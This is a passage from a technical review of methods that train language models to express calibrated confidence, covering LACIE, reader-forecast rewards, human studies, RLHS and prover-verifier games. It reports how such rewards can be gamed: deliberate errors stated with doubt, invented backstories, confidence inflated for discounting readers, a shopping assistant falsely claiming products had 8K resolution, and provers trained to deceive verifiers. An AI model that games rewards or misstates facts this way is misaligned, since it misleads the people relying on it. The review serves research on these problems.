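The LACIE models don't seem to have learned the trick. If they had, they would be wrong more often on the questions they answered. Mistral-7B's accuracy on answered questions was 59% before training and 60% after. This comparison slightly favors the trained model, because it skipped many hard questions. On the questions that the trained model answered, the untrained one got 61.6% right, which is only slightly above the trained model's 60%. For the other five models, accuracy on answered questions changed by between −1 and +5 percentage points.

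This is probably because every training pair came from Mistral-7B's ordinary attempts to answer, and DPO only shifted probability between responses of that kind. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses, so it would be more likely to discover deliberate errors. The pairs that favour wrong answers may still have had a faint effect on the base version of Llama3-70B. Training it on correctness alone raised its accuracy on answered questions from 66% to 78%, while LACIE raised it only to 69%, even though the LACIE model skipped far more questions. Those pairs could explain some of the difference, though no experiment has isolated their effect.

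### Results with the model listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested each speaker on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, using the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the confidence. AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) therefore evaluate the confidence that the listener inferred from the text, not a number that the speaker reported. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. A speaker abstains when its response contains no answer, usually because it says it doesn't know. The paper's ECE excludes abstentions and weights every confidence group equally.

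The most useful comparison is with a model trained on correctness alone. Its training was similar, but its preference pairs favoured right answers over wrong ones regardless of the listener. Each cell below gives results for the untrained, correctness-only and LACIE models, in that order.

| Speaker | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.55 | 1 / 9 / 25 |
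| Mistral-7B chat | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.23 / 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 14 / 6 / 29 |
| Llama3-8B base | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.64 / 0.37 | 13 / 10 / 35 |
| Llama3-8B chat | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.64 / 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.56 / 0.83 | 3 / 9 / 8 |
| Llama3-70B base | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.58 / 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.40 | 13 / 12 / 33 |
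| Llama3-70B chat | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.37 / 0.87 | 2 / 5 / 5 |

Before LACIE training, the base models sounded almost equally sure whether they were right or wrong, with AUROCs barely above chance. LACIE raised the AUROC of the three base models by 20.7 points on average (a point is 0.01), lowered their ECE by 7.8 points and raised their precision by 18 points. For the chat versions, AUROC rose by 12.7 points and precision by 8, and ECE fell by 10.3.

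Some of this improvement comes from training on correctness rather than from the listener. LACIE, which adds the listener, had an AUROC on average 13.3 points higher than the correctness-only model's for the base versions and 11.7 points higher for the chat versions. The advantage was 22 points for the chat version of Mistral-7B but only one point for the chat version of Llama3-8B, where the listener helped mainly by keeping recall higher.

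The listener's contribution looks smaller in the raw counts for the base version of Mistral-7B. The listener accepted about 250 wrong answers from the untrained model, 139 from the correctness-only model and 109 from the LACIE model, so training on correctness alone achieved most of the reduction. The number of right answers accepted also fell by nearly a third, from 370 to 258 with correctness-only training and 252 with LACIE. The AUROC gain is larger because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while these counts depend on a single threshold of 0.66.

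For the largest model, Llama3-70B, a simple prompt did about as well as training. The prompt, from Tian and colleagues (2023), asks the model to state a numerical confidence with its answer. Scored on that stated confidence, the model reached an AUROC of 0.69, precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.97 without abstaining. The chat version trained with LACIE had an AUROC of 0.70, precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.87. The base version trained with LACIE had a much better AUROC, 0.80, but it abstained on a third of the questions. The prompt worked less well on the two smaller models. It also doesn't address tone, which LACIE was designed to train.

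### Why the models began to abstain

After LACIE, the base models abstained on 25% to 35% of questions, even though the training data contained no abstentions. The ranking helps explain this, since it gives the top rank to a wrong answer expressed with doubt, and "I don't know" expresses only slightly more doubt.

The models mostly abstained on questions they were likely to get wrong. The untrained Mistral-7B was right on 33% of the questions that the LACIE-trained version skipped, compared with 62% of the rest. The researchers also asked the untrained model for 40 answers to each of 200 questions, half of which the trained model had skipped. Its answers tended to vary more on the skipped questions. This suggests that the trained model was drawing on uncertainty it had before training, which matters for honesty as well as calibration.

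Even so, the models lost many right answers by abstaining. The untrained Llama3-70B was right on 47% of the questions that its trained base version skipped. When abstentions were counted as wrong, accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45% for the base version of Mistral-7B and from 58% to 46% for the base version of Llama3-70B. A user might have preferred a doubtful answer to none. For example, when asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the untrained Mistral-7B correctly answered "Upside Down", while the trained model said it wasn't familiar with her work.

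The smaller Llama3 chat model abstained on only 8% of questions. Its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 57%, and its AUROC rose by 13 points. The larger chat model abstained on 5%, its accuracy fell from 74% to 73%, and its AUROC rose by 9 points. People normally use chat versions, so these results are probably a better guide to how LACIE would work in practice.

Abstention also accounts for some of LACIE's improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers trained Mistral-7B only on TriviaQA, then had other models judge its TruthfulQA answers.

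| Training | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

On this benchmark, "I don't know" generally counts as truthful but uninformative. The informative share fell by nine points, so refusals can explain only about a third of the 28-point rise in truthfulness. Most of the rest must come from informative answers, though some of those may have counted as truthful because they were hedged.

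### What the trained speaker sounds like

After LACIE training, Mistral-7B still gets the question about the Michelle Pfeiffer film wrong, but it now expresses doubt: "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure." That gives a reader a reason to check the answer. On the Pearl Harbor question, the model answers "December", gives the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and states 100% confidence.

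The researchers labelled 100 responses by hand without knowing which model had written them. After training, the model hedged more and gave fewer supporting details when it was wrong. When it was right, it gave slightly more details. They also noticed that the model often stressed how easy a question was. This gets correct answers accepted but could annoy people.

Made-up memories are a worse problem. The trained models still invented them sometimes, as the untrained Mistral-7B did about Pearl Harbor. LACIE should make such claims rarer on wrong answers, where they help persuade the listener of something false. But a convincing false memory improves the outcome when the answer is right, and the ranking doesn't penalise it. The speaker can therefore become better calibrated while giving false reasons for its confidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a penalty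 for false backstories.

### The test with people

The same Mistral-7B listener helped create the training pairs, choose the best version of each speaker during training and score the final results. The ShapeWorld experiments showed that scoring a speaker with the listener used to train it can be badly misleading. The researchers also trained one speaker with Llama3-8B as the listener. That speaker's AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.74 when trained with the Mistral-7B listener. They took this as a sign that the method works with different listeners, but they didn't report which listener did the scoring, so it is hard to tell whether the gains carried over from one listener to another.

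Human listeners are a better check than a model listener. The researchers chose 100 test questions, half of which the base version of Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and collected an answer to each from the base model and from its LACIE version. Five people recruited online accepted or rejected the answers, which the researchers presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. Excluding questions whose answers the participants already knew left 79 answers from the base model and 78 from the LACIE version.

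| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant drop, and almost as many right answers as before. This is good evidence that the speaker had learned to express doubt in English that people understood, rather than in a private code.

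The test is too small to settle much else. Each model gave only 37 right answers, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point drop in how often people accept them. Different participants saw the two models' answers, and with only five people, one unusually trusting participant could affect the comparison. The counts also don't separate doubtful answers from refusals. Rejecting "I don't know" takes no skill, so some of the fall in false accepts may come from abstention.

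The biggest gap in the human test is that people never saw answers from the correctness-only model. It achieved most of the reduction in false accepts when the listener was a model. It might have done the same with people, so the test can't show how much of the improvement required a listener in training.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a newer study, supports the idea that people respond to well-placed doubt. The researchers added hedges to an AI partner's messages. When they hedged all the incorrect messages and no others, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed. When the system placed hedges using its own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on actual errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the correct messages it had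 hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Hedging the wrong messages can do as much harm as good, even when people understand the hedges correctly.

### An outside team retrains LACIE

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied LACIE to three newer models to compare it with their own method, which scores stated confidence directly. They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps to answer, and tested on that dataset and four others. The ECE and AUROC figures below are averages over all five datasets, before and after LACIE.

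| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 74% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 56% → 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 63% → 52% |

LACIE improved calibration in all three models, but much less than in the original paper. ConfTuner did better, with average ECEs of 0.11, 0.29 and 0.19, and needed only 2,000 training responses compared with LACIE's 100,000. LACIE's loss of accuracy is more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and half its accuracy on HotpotQA, while Qwen2.5-7B lost almost nothing. Abstention could explain the losses, as it did in the original experiments, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained.

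The comparison isn't quite fair to LACIE, because it scores the percentage the model states, while LACIE trains the confidence a listener infers from the whole response. When Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, LACIE's average AUROC was below the untrained model's for Llama and Qwen and slightly above it for Ministral. These are still labels, so a closer test would have another reader judge the confidence expressed in free text. Li and colleagues ran such a test for ConfTuner, with GPT-4o as the reader, but not for LACIE.

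Li and colleagues also object that LACIE relies on a model to judge which responses sound confident, and that the model judges this inaccurately. The objection is reasonable, but the human test suggests that Mistral-7B's judgment was close enough to people's to be useful.

### Listeners that follow the speaker's reasoning

Later researchers have used listeners to train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a speaker model to predict which image people prefer. A frozen listener reads the speaker's reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability for each image. Half of the speaker's reward for its answer depends on whether it chooses correctly. The other half depends on how far the listener's probability for the correct image exceeds 0.5, and is zero if it doesn't. This training improved the speaker's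 accuracy, including on images unlike those it was trained on.

This reward avoids LACIE's problem because a deliberate error gets no reward. But it doesn't teach the speaker to express doubt, because the speaker gains by always sounding sure as well as by being accurate. Suppose there are two images, the speaker is 60% sure of its choice, and the listener adopts whatever confidence the reasoning conveys. If the speaker conveys its true 60%, the listener's probability exceeds 0.5 by 0.1 when the speaker is right, for an average reward of 0.06. If it conveys certainty, the excess is 0.5 when it is right, for an average reward of 0.30.

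In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of LACIE's creators, use reinforcement learning to train two speaker models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, to produce reasoning that other models can follow. They cut the speaker's reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and have three different listener models continue it. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

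They then tested whether the speakers were open about what influenced them, by adding a hint to each question, such as a user's opinion, and examining cases where the hint changed the answer. After training with the listener reward, each model acknowledged the hint in about four percentage points more of these cases, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Phi. Including a bonus for correct answers in the same reward mostly failed, and on three of the four benchmarks it left Qwen both less accurate and less open than before training. Training the two goals separately worked better, raising openness by about 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8. LACIE may face a similar conflict because it combines correctness and the listener's response in one ranking, although it trains on fixed pairs and rewards a different kind of response.

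### Whose confidence, and which reader

LACIE prefers responses that sound unsure when the answer is wrong, even if the model believes the answer and gives it every time. This is good for calibration, but it isn't the same as teaching the model to report its own uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) make faithful reporting the main goal in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it gives the same answer, and reward it for stating a number close to that estimate. Another model then turns the numbers into suitable hedges. Their reward also includes terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration, which discourage the model from confidently repeating a wrong answer.

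The other simplification in LACIE is its single listener. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, point out that people read the same hedge as different probabilities. Suppose half of a speaker's readers take "probably" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 80%. If they all accept answers whose probability they read as above two thirds, half will accept and half will reject the same sentence. A single listener with a fixed threshold can't represent this disagreement, so the speaker has no reason to prefer wording that everyone reads alike.

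Yeh and colleagues represent each statement by a distribution of the confidence that readers might infer from it, which captures both the average and how much readers agree. They correct the average using known right and wrong answers, then look up hedges with a similar distribution and have a language model rewrite the statement with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the correction. But they used a handful of language models in place of human readers to assign probabilities to the hedges, so the range of interpretations may not match the range among people.

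## Rewarding text that gives readers calibrated forecasts

LACIE trains a speaker to give one short answer that a listener accepts or rejects. People often ask for something longer, such as a paragraph about a disease, and later use it to answer questions they hadn't thought of when they asked. Such a paragraph makes many claims, and a single number can't express the speaker's confidence in each one. Band and colleagues therefore score the reader's forecasts instead of the text. Their speaker writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

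### Calibration relative to a reader

Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z the text that the speaker wrote. The reader is a function f that turns the question and the text into a forecast, f(x, z), which gives a probability for each possible answer. The speaker is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the strictest version, this means that for every forecast p and every answer a:

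P(y = a | f(x, z) = p) = p(a)

For example, suppose a doctor reads a model's notes and forecasts a 60% chance of condition A and a 40% chance of condition B. Across all cases where the doctor makes this forecast, 60% of patients should turn out to have A and 40% should have B. Confidence calibration is a weaker form of calibration that applies only to the reader's top answer. When the reader gives that answer a 60% chance, it should be right 60% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this weaker form.

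Calibrated forecasts support good decisions because the reader can use them as the real odds. Suppose the doctor can either treat the most likely condition or order another test. Treating the right condition has a loss of 0, treating the wrong one has a loss of 1, and ordering the test has a loss of 0.3. The doctor should treat when the forecast for the top condition is above 70%. At 80%, treating has an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than the loss from the test. But if the notes make the doctor 80% sure in cases where the top condition is right only half the time, the expected loss from treating is actually 0.5, and the doctor should have ordered the test.

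Band and colleagues apply a theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2021) that generalizes this. If forecasts meet the strict version of calibration, a reader who chooses the action that looks best under the forecast does at least as well on average as with any other way of using it, no matter how large the loss from each kind of mistake. The reader can also work out the average loss in advance. Confidence calibration gives the same guarantees only for choices like the doctor's, between acting on the top answer and holding back.

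The theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are informative. A speaker that is right on 60% of questions can meet the weaker version by always leaving the reader 60% sure. But the logarithmic reward favours informative text. Suppose this speaker could separate its answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. Conveying that difference would raise its average reward from −0.67 to −0.47 if each answer is scored as either right or wrong.

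### Two stages of training

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and questions from TriviaQA. They rewrote each question as a request for a paragraph. One request was about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship.

The first stage teaches the model to write paragraphs that express confidence. For each of 10,000 requests, the model wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude 2 summarised them in a single paragraph. The summary stated each claim with a confidence that reflected how many of the eight paragraphs made it. If six of them named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give that title a 75% chance of being right. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write such a summary directly. This relies on the finding, described earlier, that agreement among a base model's answers is a fairly good guide to whether they are right.

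The second stage is reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions. Asking people or a large model to read every paragraph would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. It has two parts. One is a 3-billion-parameter model that extracts every candidate answer from the paragraph. The other is a 7-billion-parameter model that assigns a probability to each candidate. The reward is:

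ln f(x, z)(y) − 5 × |1 − sum of the probabilities| − KL penalty

Several features of this set-up keep the speaker from earning reward in unwanted ways:

- Claude had instructions to ignore what it already knew when it made the forecasts that the surrogate learned from. Otherwise the reader could supply the answer itself, and the speaker would get the credit.
- An answer that the first part doesn't extract gets a probability of zero. The speaker can't earn reward with a confident paragraph that never commits to an answer.
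- The second part scores each candidate separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. A speaker torn between two titles could claim to be 95% sure of each and earn ln(0.95), or −0.05, whichever was right. The normalisation term takes away 4.5 for this, because the probabilities add up to 1.9.
- The KL penalty keeps the speaker close to the fine-tuned model, which makes it harder to find odd wording that the surrogate misreads as confidence in the right answer.

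The weight of 5 on the normalisation term is more than enough to discourage inflated probabilities. Multiplying every probability by a factor k above 1 adds ln(k) to the reward, which is always less than k − 1, so with any weight above 1, inflation lowers the total reward.

This reward gives a speaker no credit for a deliberate error stated with doubt, whereas LACIE's ranking and a logarithmic score on a single answer do. Such an error leaves the correct answer with a probability of zero, which earns the lowest possible reward.

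### One paragraph from text to reward

After training, the model answered the request about the apple barrel with a paragraph that gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%. Suppose the surrogate extracts all four as candidates and copies the percentages. They add up to 1, so there is no normalisation penalty. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so the reward is ln(0.75), or −0.29, before the KL penalty. The researchers also added a constant of 5 to every reward, which doesn't change the comparisons below.

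The table shows what the paragraph would have earned if another book had been correct. The researchers treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the lowest logarithm is −9.21.

| Correct book | Reward for this paragraph | Reward for claiming certainty in *Treasure Island* |
|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* | −0.29 | 0 |
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* | −1.90 | −9.21 |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | −3.00 | −9.21 |
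| A book the paragraph doesn't name | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| Average, if the stated percentages are the true odds | −1.11 | −2.30 |

The speaker scores much better when it states its doubt than when it is falsely certain. But the last 5%, for "another book", adds nothing to its score, because the reader can't assign probability to a title it hasn't seen. The speaker would do slightly better, with an average of −1.06, by dividing that 5% among the three titles it names. The reward therefore discourages the speaker from saying that all its candidates may be wrong. The paper's appendix has five sample paragraphs that list rival answers, and in four of them the percentages add up to 100, leaving nothing for an unlisted answer. In one, on the enzymes that activate a protein complex called mTORC1, the correct answer got 10% and two wrong ones shared the other 90%.

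### Results on questions

Band and colleagues compared their model with a strong baseline, the same Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to write paragraphs that contain the correct answer, with no reward for expressing confidence. They also tested the fine-tuned model from their first stage. Each cell below gives accuracy (the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right) and then the ECE of the reader's forecasts. The simulated reader is Claude.

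| Test | Trained for factuality | After fine-tuning on summaries | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
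| BioASQ (expert biomedical questions) | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |

The final model has a much lower ECE than the factuality model, with about the same accuracy. It was trained only on TriviaQA, so the results on the other datasets show that the skill transfers. It transfers least to BioASQ, where the reader's confidence was still off by 34 points on average.

The factuality model was bound to do badly on ECE because it expresses no doubt. The researchers set its confidence at 100%, so its ECE is simply its error rate. The fine-tuned model is a more useful comparison, because fine-tuning needs no reader. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning produced about four fifths of the improvement in ECE over the factuality model. Reinforcement learning with the surrogate reader produced the rest, and also raised accuracy by nearly four points. On SciQ, it produced just under half of the improvement.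 The researchers did not test whether they could get the same gain without a reader by scoring the stated confidence directly, as *LoVeC* (2025) does for long-form text.

The test with people is the best evidence that the speaker hadn't learned a private code, since the surrogate reader had learned from the same Claude model that served as the simulated reader. But the readers were unusual. Of 117 people recruited online, only 32 gave the expected reading of an example chosen to be unambiguous. The researchers kept the 15 who did best on a longer test, then dropped five whose readings later diverged from Claude's. They also asked everyone to take the paragraphs literally and ignore their prior knowledge. The result shows that careful, literal-minded people can get calibrated forecasts from the text, but not that ordinary readers would.

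### Biographies and vaguer claims

The researchers also asked the model for short biographies of 500 people on Wikipedia, a task it hadn't trained on. They scored every claim rather than one answer per paragraph. Claude split each biography into claims, removed subjective ones, checked the rest against Wikipedia and assigned a confidence to each. For expressions of confidence without a number, it used a list of how people interpret them on average, in which "almost certain" means 95%, "likely" 75% and "possible" 30%.

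| Model | Accuracy of claims | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| After fine-tuning on summaries | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| After reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the one trained for factuality, even though nothing in its training rewarded correct claims. Band and colleagues attribute this to vaguer claims. On the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco, the factuality model wrote that she joined the FBI's list of ten most wanted fugitives in 1985, while the fine-tuned model wrote that the police had arrested her several times and that it didn't know the details. A vague claim is more likely to be true, and it counts as much as a precise one. If a biography makes ten precise claims and four are right, its accuracy is 40%. Replacing three of the wrong claims with vaguer, true ones raises that to 70% without any gain in the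 model's knowledge.

Being vague can be an honest way to deal with ignorance, and leaving out a date is better for the reader than inventing one. But the score should take into account how much a biography says. This is less of a problem on the question-answering tests, because the question determines how precise the answer must be. On those tests, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the factuality model only on BioASQ, by half a point.

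### A reader who halves every number

The definition depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and badly miscalibrated for another. Suppose a reader halves any confidence the speaker states, and the speaker assigns its answer a 40% chance of being right.

| Speaker states | Halving reader believes | Average reward with the halving reader | Average reward with a literal reader |
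|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | −0.78 | −0.67 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.67 | −1.05 |
| 100% | 50% | −0.69 | minus infinity |

If the reader halves every stated probability, the speaker does best by stating 80% for claims that are right 40% of the time. The reader then ends up 40% confident, so the speaker counts as calibrated. But a reader who takes the same text literally will be 80% sure of those claims.

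Exaggeration also stops working when the speaker is more than 50% sure. The halving reader never gives a claim more than a 50% chance of being true, so a speaker that is 50% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by stating 100%, and the reader can't tell them apart.

Whether the speaker is lying when it says 80% is debatable. It doesn't believe the number, but it expects the reader to discount it and is trying to give them a true belief. It could still be called dishonest, because "80%" has a public meaning and other people may read the text or check it later. A phrase like "fairly sure" means only what people take it to mean, so choosing the phrase that a particular reader will understand correctly is just good communication. For numbers, then, being literally honest and informing a reader who discounts them are different goals, and the reward favours informing the reader.

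People sometimes discount what an AI tells them. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had people answer a two-choice question, such as which art period a painting came from, then see an AI's advice with its confidence and revise their answer. The advice was actually the averaged answers of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. People changed their responses only about half the time. The researchers modelled this behaviour and used the model to find the stated confidence that would lead to the best final answers, which was higher than the calibrated confidence. In a follow-up with new participants on two tasks, advice with exaggerated confidence raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with calibrated advice.

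Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that this exaggeration can mislead people and don't recommend it in practice. It probably worked because the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% to 73% of the time, so anything that made them follow the advice more was likely to help. The same exaggeration could do harm if the advice were worse. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice and underconfident AI led them to reject right advice, and that both made their joint decisions worse.

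Readers can also trust a model too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People's confidence was much worse calibrated, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. With readers like these, the reward would favour understating confidence. People may discount a number that differs from their own first answer but trust fluent prose about something they don't know. A speaker trained on one kind of reader could therefore mislead the other.

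### How people read confidence phrases

People differ widely in how they read phrases such as "likely" and "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a common event rather than a rare one. After controlling for how common the events were, they gave it a higher probability for severe outcomes than for mild ones. A review of 24 studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found an average of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely", again with wide variation.

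Some of this variation comes from differences between people. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that individuals are fairly consistent, so that one person always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. If so, a speaker could in principle learn how a particular user reads its phrases. Other studies cast doubt on this consistency, because the same person may read a phrase differently in different contexts.

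The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people share a bias when they interpret a standard set of phrases, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. This is a milder form of the halving reader's bias. Suppose people take a phrase defined as 90% to mean 75%. A speaker with the logarithmic reward would learn to use that phrase for claims to which it assigns a 75% probability. An auditor who checked the text against the official definitions would find it overconfident, even though its readers were getting accurate forecasts.

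A speaker can avoid ambiguous phrases by using numbers. Band and colleagues' model mostly states percentages for its main answers, and they acknowledge that this makes its confidence easy to read. The reward can encourage this if the readers in training interpret phrases differently and each reader is scored separately. Suppose a claim is 42% likely, and half the readers take "possible" to mean 20% while the other half take it to mean 64%. The average reward for writing "possible" is −0.79, compared with −0.68 for writing "42%" if everyone takes it literally. But if the researchers average the readers' forecasts before scoring them, the average is 42% either way, and the speaker has no reason to prefer the number. The ShapeWorld ensemble averaged its listeners before scoring, which worked well against nonsense but would not discourage ambiguous phrases.

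Language models are imperfect stand-ins for such varied readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models turn these phrases into numbers much as people do, but that the numbers also depend on how probable the model already rates the statement. Such a model would read "possibly *Treasure Island*" as more confident than "possibly *Tom Sawyer*" because it already gives the right answer a higher probability, and the speaker would be rewarded for information the reader already had. Telling the model to ignore background knowledge may not fully prevent this.

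A more realistic surrogate reader could have known human biases. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a language model in games where the receiver's beliefs follow formulas from psychology and economics. Each game uses a newly drawn receiver, and some react too little to evidence while others react too much. Training a speaker with a similar mix of readers would make it harder for the speaker to exploit any one reader's habits.

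### Rewarding the decisions people make

Two newer methods reward a speaker for what people decide after reading its text. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The model lists features for the reader to look for instead of giving a verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw explanations by leading models of early 2026. These explanations were nearly useless, and people were right only 51.3% of the time, partly because the explanations tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who wrote the text.

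The researchers then trained a simulator on these decisions to predict what share of people would answer "AI" after reading a given text and explanation. When human accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points between two explanations of the same text, the simulator picked the better one 72% of the time. They used the simulator to train Qwen 3.6 27B to write explanations. The reward was the logarithm of the predicted share of correct decisions, with a KL penalty and a length penalty. In a new randomised experiment, people who read the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time, at least eight points more than with any of the alternatives, which included training on human preferences and training the model to detect AI text itself. On a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, accuracy reached 61.7%, over ten points higher than with a prompted model.

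This is stronger evidence than Band and colleagues' human test, because the simulator learned from real people and the final test didn't select for literal readers. It also shows that knowing the answer and helping someone else reach it are separate skills, since the leading models were themselves good at detecting AI text.

Shu and colleagues use the logarithm as a stand-in for the share of correct decisions, but the two rewards differ when the speaker is unsure. Suppose the speaker is 60% sure that an AI wrote the text. The logarithmic reward is highest on average if 60% of readers answer "AI", which makes them right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If all readers answered "AI", they would be right 60% of the time. The logarithm therefore encourages the speaker to convey its doubt, even though readers then make fewer correct decisions. Both rewards depend only on whether readers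 reach the right answer, not on whether the features the speaker lists led it to its own conclusion or are real signs of AI writing.

The other method bases the reward on the consequences of a decision. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that can see each product's features and price. A simulated customer has to ask the assistant for this information before deciding what to buy. In ordinary preference training, the customer rates the conversation straight away, which rewards the assistant for raising the customer's expectations. In RLHS, the customer learns whether the product met their requirement before giving a rating. The assistant can't improve that outcome by misdescribing the product, so it has less reason to do so.

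The researchers tested both versions of the assistant with 200 people.

| | Rated straight away | Rated after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings often led them to buy the wrong product. In one example, it told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did. The assistant could see the correct features, so this was a failure of honesty more than of calibration.

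Feedback after the fact helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the assistant had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. If the training feedback has the same gap, an assistant can protect its ratings by being too discouraging.

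## Prover-verifier games and solutions a weaker model can check

In reference games, the listener shares the speaker's interests, and LACIE and Band and colleagues use fixed listener models that take what they read largely at face value. A prover-verifier game trains the listener (the verifier) as well as the speaker (the prover), and the prover tries to deceive the verifier. The prover is the stronger model and supports its answer with an argument. The verifier is too weak to find the answer reliably, but it may be able to check an argument for it. These games teach the prover to write solutions that a weaker reader can check for errors, a property called legibility, rather than to express doubt.

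### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is trained to give the correct answer, by minimising −ln P(correct answer), where P is the probability it assigns. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the truth, by minimising −ln P(yes). Their goals are therefore the same when the correct answer is yes and opposed when it is no.

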